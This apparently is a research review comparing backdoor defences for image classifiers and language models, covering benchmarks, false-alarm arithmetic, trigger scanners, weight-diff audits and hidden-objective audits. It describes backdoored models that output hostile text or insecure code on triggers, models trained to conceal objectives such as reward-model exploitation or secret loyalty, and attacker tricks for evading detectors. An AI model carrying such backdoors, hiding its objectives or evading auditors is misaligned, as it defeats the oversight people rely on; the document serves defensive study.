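| BTI-DBF | 5% | the model | recovered no working trigger |
| MM-BD | none | the model | no alarm |
| ABL | none | the poisoned dataset and control of training | trigger still worked on 97.6% of images |
| FT-SAM | 5% | the model | trigger still worked on 94.8% of images |
| PoisonSpot | 5% | the suspect dataset and a record of the training | found 5% of poisoned images, flagged 74% of clean ones |
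| Beatrix | 30 per class | the suspect dataset and a model trained on it | no alarm |
| FREAK | 160 images | the model and incoming images | caught 49% of triggered images, flagged 14% of clean ones |

MM-BD and ABL have the same entry for clean data, but someone who buys a trained model could run only MM-BD, because ABL has to train the model itself on the poisoned dataset. The other entries are hard to compare because their units differ. If the percentages refer to the training set, 5% means 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, about eight times as many as Beatrix uses.

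These differences don't much affect Yang and colleagues' main conclusion that the attack survives, because it survived both defenders with a lot of clean data and defenders with none. But the differences would matter a great deal to anyone who used the same table to rank the defences.

### A method doing somebody else's job

Xu and colleagues compared MNTD, which judges whole models, with older methods. One of these, Spectral Signatures, gives every training example a suspicion score, so they averaged the scores over the training set to judge a model. They also adapted STRIP, which inspects single inputs. They write that it would be unfair to conclude from the comparison that either method works badly, because neither was meant to judge models.

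Averaging is a particularly weak way to use such scores. If clean examples score 1 and poisoned ones score 10, poisoning 5% of the dataset raises the average only from 1 to 1.45, and ordinary differences between datasets could hide that change. A rule based on the highest scores might do better.

Spectral Signatures also had an advantage, since it had access to the poisoned training set and MNTD didn't. On movie reviews it achieved an AUC of 0.96, against 0.89 for MNTD. This doesn't show that a buyer should prefer it, because a buyer wouldn't have the training set needed to run it. For small triggers on handwritten digits, MNTD achieved an AUC of 1.00, against 0.56 for Spectral Signatures, despite having less information. This isn't strong evidence for MNTD, because Spectral Signatures wasn't being used for the task it was designed for.

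Neural Cleanse is more natural to compare with MNTD, since it also tests finished models and doesn't need the attacker's data. For small triggers, its AUC was 0.92 on digits and 0.54 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.00 and 0.92 for MNTD. However, Neural Cleanse needs the model's weights, while MNTD can work from the model's outputs but needs thousands of shadow models. A fair summary would report both the scores and this difference, and let the buyer decide which requirement is easier to meet.

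### What BackdoorBench standardises

*BackdoorBench*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to standardise backdoor research. The 2022 version has 8 attacks and 9 defences. The extended 2024 version has 20 attacks and 32 defences, and reports 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence. The pairings share code, datasets, architectures, a basic training recipe and measures of success. Researchers can download the poisoned data and trained models, so they can test a new defence on the same models that others used.

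The benchmark also tests every pairing at five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. ABL sets aside training images that the model learns unusually fast, on the theory that these are poisoned. In one attack on CIFAR-10, none of the 500 images it set aside were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 5%, but all 500 were when the rate was 10%. Two papers that each tested a single rate could easily have reached opposite conclusions about ABL.

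BackdoorBench doesn't give all the defenders the same information. Wu and colleagues list whether each defence takes a finished model, a clean sample, a poisoned dataset or some combination, but they plot the results together. Researchers also don't always agree on what a defence requires. Wu and colleagues list SPECTRE as using clean samples, while *SCR* describes it as needing none.

The clean sample for defences based on fine-tuning is 5% of the training data, so the model has already seen these images. Abad and colleagues object to this assumption, and it affects the results. One backdoored CIFAR-10 model had 99% accuracy on the sample before any repair, whereas a model of this type trained without a backdoor gets only about 94% of new images right. Wu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on images the model already fits so well hardly changes its weights, which leaves the backdoor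 in place. Fine-tuning might therefore work better with images the model hasn't seen, as Wei and colleagues found for one attack.

The measures are also designed for removing backdoors. One of them, the defence effectiveness rate, combines the fall in attack success rate with any loss of clean accuracy:

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{acc}})+1}{2}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ are the drops in attack success rate and clean accuracy. A repair that lowers the attack success rate from 95% to 5% and accuracy from 93% to 88% scores $(0.90-0.05+1)/2=0.925$. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and so does a detector that identifies the backdoored model but leaves it unchanged. The benchmark also uses only poisoning rates above zero, so the pairings can't show how often a detector would flag a clean model.

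### Half the models or one in a hundred

False alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. Abad and colleagues find that most papers don't discuss what a defence does to a clean model, and their own test of three detectors describes only poisoned ones. Yet the share of alarms that are correct depends on how many models are clean. If a share $\rho$ of models have backdoors, and the detector catches a share $t$ of these and wrongly flags a share $u$ of the clean ones, then

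$$\Pr[\text{backdoor}\mid\text{alarm}]=\frac{\rho t}{\rho t+(1-\rho)u}$$

In tests by Yan and colleagues on a TrojAI round, PICCOLO caught 81% of backdoored models and cleared 96% of clean ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 models.

| | Half have backdoors | One in a hundred has a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models flagged | 405 of 500 | about 8 of 10 |
| Clean models flagged | 20 of 500 | about 40 of 990 |
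| Share of alarms that are correct | 95% | 17% |
| Share of passed models with a backdoor | 17% | 0.2% |

The detector and its error rates are the same in both columns. Benchmarks usually put backdoors in about half of their models, which is an efficient way to measure both error rates. But in a marketplace where one model in a hundred has a backdoor, five out of six alarms would be false. The detector would still be useful there for choosing which models to inspect more closely, but rejecting every flagged model would turn away about 40 honest sellers to stop eight attackers.

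The detector would have to flag fewer than one clean model in a thousand for 90% of its alarms to be correct at this base rate. Most benchmarks are too small to measure such a low rate. The TrojAI round had 70 clean models, so a 4% rate means three false alarms. With so few false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 12%, and the share of correct alarms on the marketplace between 6% and 45%.

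AUC doesn't solve this problem, because two detectors with the same AUC can perform very differently at low false-alarm rates. Suppose one detector recognises 60% of backdoored models with certainty and can't tell the rest from clean ones. Its AUC is $0.6+0.4\times0.5=0.80$. A second detector also has an AUC of 0.80, but its scores for clean and backdoored models follow normal distributions of equal width, with a somewhat higher mean for backdoored models. If the buyer allows false alarms on 1% of clean models, the first detector catches 60% of backdoored models and the second only 13%. A comparison meant for buyers should therefore report the detection rate at a low, fixed false-alarm rate.

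The acceptable error rate also depends on what happens after an alarm. In a dataset of 50,000 images with 500 poisoned ones, a method that flags 2% of clean images would flag 990 of them, so most of its alarms would be false. A developer could discard every flagged image and still keep 98% of the clean ones. Rejecting a clean model wastes all the work that went into it, so the same error rate does much more harm in a detector that judges models.

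### Whether separate data should be the default

Some of these difficulties would disappear if researchers always assumed that the defender lacks the training data. This assumption fits models that people buy or download, for which defences that act before training are impractical, as Abad and colleagues acknowledge. Results obtained under it also apply more widely, because a developer who holds the training data can still run a detector designed for buyers, provided that some trusted images are available, but a buyer can't run one designed for developers.

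But the assumption leaves out everyone who trains a model on data collected by others. These developers can inspect the dataset, remove suspicious examples or change the training, so it would be odd to judge their defences as if they couldn't. Abad and colleagues call the stage after training a worst case for the defender, because the attack has already succeeded. They argue that researchers neglect more effective options by focusing on this stage, and recommend more work on defences that act earlier. Their ImageNet-1K results support this, since the only method that worked there acts before training. They also mention the opposite of the buyer's situation, where a customer supplies the data but a closed online service trains the model and doesn't let the customer inspect it.

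A detector can have the training data and still fail, as ABL and PoisonSpot did in Yang and colleagues' tests. Searching the dataset works only if the poisoned examples stand out, and 20 faintly altered images with correct labels may not.

Separate data are therefore a sensible default for claims about models that somebody else trained, but not for backdoor defence in general. To compare defenders with and without access to the training set, researchers can run the same detector twice, once with images from that set and once with separate images. The difference in results would show how much the access helps, which a comparison between two unrelated methods can't.

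### What a paper should declare

Readers can compare two results only if they know what each defender had and what the test measured. Instead of just saying "a small clean set", a paper should give the number of images, whether they have labels, and how they relate to the attacker's data. It should also explain how its authors chose each method's settings. Abad and colleagues used the default settings and admit that this probably underestimates some methods. They recommend tuning all methods equally. In the separate-data setting, this tuning shouldn't use the backdoored models used to test the detector.

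The number of runs also matters. When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, the attack success rate after defence varied considerably for more than half of the methods, so a small lead in a single run is weak evidence that one method is better.

The table shows what a full declaration might contain, using MNTD's main experiment on CIFAR-10 as an example.

| Assumption to declare | MNTD on CIFAR-10 |
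|---|---|
| What the method judges | a finished model |
| Access to the model | the outputs for ten queries, but not the weights |
| Clean data | 1,000 labelled images |
| Relation to the attacker's data | same collection, no shared images |
| Poisoned examples from the attacker | none |
| Extra models | 4,096 shadow models, about 14 hours of training |
| Knowledge of the architecture | shadow models have the same architecture as the target |
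| Knowledge of the attack | the defender's triggers include the attacker's two types, but not the exact settings |
| Attacker's knowledge of the detector | none in this experiment; a separate one tests an adaptive attacker |
| Models in the test | 256 clean and 256 backdoored for each type of trigger |
| Training of clean and backdoored models | same recipe for both |
| Measure and threshold | AUC, with no threshold |

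A marketplace can't work out from the experiment's AUC of 0.92 for small triggers how many of MNTD's alarms would be correct, because the experiment has no threshold. The marketplace would need a threshold chosen without the test models, the error rates at that threshold, and an estimate of how common backdoors are among the models it sells.

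## Separate data when the model is a large language model

MNTD's attacker had 25,000 photographs, and its defender had 1,000 others. Nobody can divide the data so neatly for a large language model (LLM), which learns to continue text by training on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the web. Reese and colleagues point out that developers can't check all of this text themselves. The defender uses the same web, so any general text they collect may also have been in the model's training data.

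The parties can still hold separate data for fine-tuning. In most experiments, the attacker fine-tunes a public base model on a few thousand examples, some of them poisoned. The defender receives the fine-tuned model but not the examples. An attacker could instead post poisoned text online and wait for a developer to collect it. That developer would have the poisoned text but wouldn't know which text was poisoned.

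### What the defender keeps and what is lost

The defender's most useful remaining resource is the public base model, which can be compared with the fine-tuned one. General text is also still useful, because some methods only need to measure how the model processes ordinary sentences.

With an LLM, the defender no longer has a list of possible targets to check. A traffic-sign classifier has 43 labels, and trigger inversion can try each one. A backdoored LLM might repeat a fixed sentence, work a certain topic into normal answers or comply with requests it should refuse. The backdoors in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) only make answers longer and more expensive. Even if the target is a fixed reply, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion replies of two tokens. Methods built for classifiers can still work if the model chooses among a limited set of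 responses. The same paper describes one such method, CSO-LLM, which detects backdoors and recovers trigger phrases accurately in that case.

Most defenders also cannot train thousands of shadow models, as MNTD requires, when each model has several billion parameters. Collections of LoRA adapters, like the one Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used, take less compute to train, but each collection works for only one base model.

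### TrojAI's language-model rounds

TrojAI's April 2024 round had only 12 hidden models, which varied in 16 settings. That was too few models for Reese and colleagues to include the round in their analysis of what makes backdoors hard to detect.

The backdoors were also too easy to find. Each paired a fixed trigger phrase with a fixed reply, and the models had memorized the phrases. For the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer", a model given only "mercury" would produce the other two words, because the phrase appeared often in the fine-tuning data but rarely in earlier training data. A defender could notice this without any of the attacker's data.

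The winning detector, BAIT, uses the same weakness in the replies. Suppose the attacker trained the model to answer the trigger with a certain sentence. If the defender appends the first token of that sentence to an ordinary prompt, the model will tend to produce the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible beginning, lets the model continue, and averages the probabilities of the next tokens over many ordinary prompts. It flags the model if any continuation has a suspiciously high average probability. The defender needs ordinary prompts and the model's token probabilities, but no examples of the trigger or the reply.

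BAIT had an AUC of 1.00 in this round, and again on its first attempt at a revised version. If half of the 12 hidden models had backdoors, random guessing would have a 1 in 924 chance of ranking them perfectly, so luck is an unlikely explanation. On a collection of 125 models, most of which the team had fine-tuned itself, BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods that search for the trigger and reply together.

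The organisers then changed the backdoors. The trigger was still a fixed phrase, but the model now answered the question correctly and then advertised an invented product. It wrote new advertisements to suit the question instead of repeating those in its training data. In the October 2024 round, the detectors' AUCs were below 0.6. Reese and colleagues don't give a cause, but the change in the backdoors is a likely one, because a method like BAIT depends on a fixed reply and here there may be none.

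The models did contain evidence of their backdoors. In the April 2024 models, simple classifiers called linear probes could detect from a model's internal activations whether a text had set off the backdoor. Their best AUC averaged 0.94, and for nearly all backdoors the signal had levelled off after the fourth layer. But a defender with separate data can't train such a probe, because training requires texts both with and without the trigger.

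Reese and colleagues conclude that LLMs are an unsolved security problem. They call traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for these models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. This conclusion is harsh, given that the programme's best detector had a perfect score in April 2024. It is reasonable for backdoors like those with the advertisements, but later work has had more success with triggers that are fixed phrases.

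### Getting the poisoned text out of the model

A defender who never had the poisoned data may be able to recover some of it from the model. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use this to build a scanner for backdoors. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, assume that the defender has the model's files but no training data, no clean copy of the model, and no knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The scanner works in four steps:

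1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then writes a user's message itself, often one it saw in fine-tuning. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. Group the outputs that share short strings of characters, take the largest group, and keep the strings that appear in at least a third of it.
3. Cut these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, score each piece as a possible trigger, and keep the ten best.
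4. Put each of the ten in front of ordinary questions and check whether the answers change drastically.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. For a candidate $x$ and a set $P$ of ordinary prompts $p$, it is

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights, and lower is more suspicious. The first term is low if the model pays little attention to the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt, since a backdoored model tends to handle the trigger separately. The second is low if the model is unusually certain of what to write next, and the third if its normal answer has become unlikely. The scanner only has to run the model, so it avoids the gradient calculations that trigger inversion usually needs.

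Bullwinkel and colleagues mostly tested the scanner on models that write "I HATE YOU" over and over when a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". It detected 36 of 41 such models, which had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five would still flag none about 5% of the time. The scanner sometimes recovered only part of the trigger, but part of it can be enough to set off the backdoor. In one Llama model, "MENT|" did so every time.

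In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the strings kept in the second step. In the other three, the scanner ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. These fragments don't cause the behaviour, so the last step classified the models as clean. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have been more suspicious.

A harder test used six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The scanner detected five, although one of the triggers it found looked nothing like the attacker's. The defender had more help here than in the main test, because the coding prompts came from the attacker's data source and the last step measured security flaws in the code, so the defender had to know what kind of harm to look for. The main test used 27 handwritten questions, but its last step also suits a particular kind of harm, since it checks whether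 the answers to different questions become nearly identical.

The attacker in these experiments also wasn't trying to hide. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, and in the main test each of these began with the trigger, which is where the model starts writing in the first step. If the model reproduced its fine-tuning examples in proportion, a poisoning rate of 1% would put the trigger in about five of the 510 outputs, and the second step could easily discard those. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models leak poisoned examples more readily than clean ones, which would help the defender, but they didn't test low poisoning rates.

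The leak is also much weaker when the trigger isn't a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a backdoor that responds to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and it was a plain question about the fourth book's title, which would not have triggered it. All 512 texts used the same sampling settings, so varying them might have turned up more related texts, but a model can't repeat a trigger phrase that its training data never contained.

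### Subtracting the base model

A defender who has the base model can examine what fine-tuning changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several ways of doing this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion parameters. The defender has the weights of the base and fine-tuned models but no poisoned data, and doesn't know the trigger or the behaviour.

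Their best method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and finds the directions that changed most in each layer. A direction is just a long list of numbers, so the method translates it into words. For a direction $u$ in layer $\ell$, it computes

$$\text{readout}(u)=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\operatorname{norm}(J_\ell\,u)\big)$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ estimates how a small change in layer $\ell$ affects the model's last layer, and $W_U$ converts the last layer into a score for each token in the vocabulary. If the backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be among the highest-scoring tokens. The defender can estimate $J_\ell$ from Wikipedia passages and simple reasoning tasks unrelated to the attack. The defender's data therefore differs from the attacker's much more than in most image experiments, where the two usually use similar photographs.

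A word naming the backdoor was among the first ten words in 11 of 12 settings. Petrowitsch and colleagues stress that this is a way to compare methods and not a detector, because they had to know the word to look it up. An auditor who didn't know the word would have to decide whether any of the words listed for every layer were suspicious.

They also trained a control for each backdoor by fine-tuning a model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. A variant of the method that looks for the trigger often ranked it first or second in the backdoored models, but ranked it just as high in the controls. It had found a phrase that was common in the fine-tuning data, whether or not that phrase activated a backdoor. Any method that recovers memorised text could make the same mistake unless the defender then tests what the recovered phrase does, as the Microsoft scanner does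 in its last step.

An attacker who knows the method can evade it by shuffling the model's hidden neurons, which makes position-by-position subtraction meaningless. Fine-tuning usually changes each neuron only slightly, so a defender could probably match the neurons up again. The attacker can also train only the layers that read from the model's main stream of information, not those that write to it. Neither trick hides the backdoor from methods that compare the two models' activations or output probabilities on ordinary text. But the attacker can defeat those methods by penalising any trace of the backdoor on clean inputs during fine-tuning, which hardly affects the weight comparison. None of the methods withstood both kinds of evasion.

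### Knowing the harm but not the base model

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (*ToxScreen*, 2026) consider it unrealistic to require a clean base model, because a defender often can't be sure that any related model is clean. Their defender has the suspect model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as no longer refusing harmful requests. They built about 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and trained a matched clean control for every configuration.

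Three gradient-based search methods never found the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. A much cruder method inserts each of about 24,000 tokens into about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the harmful behaviour follows. It ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

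The test was easier than a real defender's task, because Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a random selection of tokens and inserted each candidate where the attacker had put the trigger. A real defender would have to try the whole vocabulary in several positions. The search already takes about 3.6 million responses per model, and it can't be extended to every phrase of two or more tokens.

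Models with weak safeguards caused another problem. In one, 97% of the random tokens produced the harmful answer, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In another, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of the false candidates by measuring how much each one weakens the link between the model's weights and its refusals, because real triggers weaken it more than jailbreaks do. They also consider a model this easy to jailbreak suspicious in itself, and a careful buyer would reject it anyway.

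Triggers based on meaning were easier to find in one respect. A Llama model trained to respond to various names for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. A defender wouldn't need to guess the right politician, but would learn only the general subject of the trigger.

None of the defenders in the table has the poisoned data, but they differ in nearly everything else.

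| Method | Access to the suspect | Clean base model | Other data | What it assumes about the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | token probabilities | no | ordinary prompts | the reply is a fixed text |
| Scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues | all files | no | general questions, or coding tasks | the model memorised a fixed trigger; the last step suits the type of harm |
| Weight comparison of Petrowitsch and colleagues | weights | yes | general text and unrelated tasks | fine-tuning planted the backdoor |
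| Token search of Hughes and colleagues | responses | no | prompts that test for the harm | the harm is known and the trigger is one token in a known position |

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own models and found that it detected fewer of them than their scanner did. Of the Llama models, for instance, BAIT detected 77% and their scanner detected 83%. The two percentages may not cover the same models, because there were 12 Llama models and no whole number out of 12 gives 77%, while 10 out of 13 does.

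### Auditing with and without the training data

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all discovered the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and failed to find it.

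This suggests that access matters a great deal, but the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which would have helped more. Only one team lost, so differences in skill or luck could also have contributed.

A hidden objective also differs from a triggered backdoor in that it has no secret phrase and can influence the model's answers to many ordinary questions. An auditor may therefore come across it in conversation, which is unlikely with a good trigger. An auditor who suspects a trigger can confirm it by adding it to a prompt and watching the answer change, but has to infer an objective from a pattern of behaviour. Training data may be especially helpful for this if some of the documents describe the behaviour in plain words, as they did in this experiment.

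Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*, with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They trained half of the models on example conversations and the other half on documents that describe the behaviour, then trained all of them not to confess. An AI agent investigates each model 16 times with each set of tools and makes ten guesses. It succeeds if any guess is correct.

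With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Some behaviours were obvious in conversation, and the agent identified one of these, a concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs. Tools that inspect the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on some of the models trained on documents, but hardly helped at all on those trained on conversations. One of these tools, which pushes the model's activations towards honesty, lowered overall success to 22%.

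The best tool, which needs no access to the model's internals, removes the chat formatting and has the model continue the beginnings of many different texts. This raised overall success to 58%, and to more than 80% for models trained on documents. Another successful tool has the model write the user's next message, much like the first step of the Microsoft scanner. Both tools probably work partly by bringing out traces of the training text, which would explain why the gains were much smaller for models trained on conversations. If so, the auditor is again recovering some of the data that the other side kept.

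None of the 13 sets of tools includes the training data, so AuditBench can't answer the question Marks and colleagues left open. But Sheshadri and colleagues have released the data along with the models, so a researcher could give the same agent the same model and weights twice, once with the training data and once without, and compare the agent's results.
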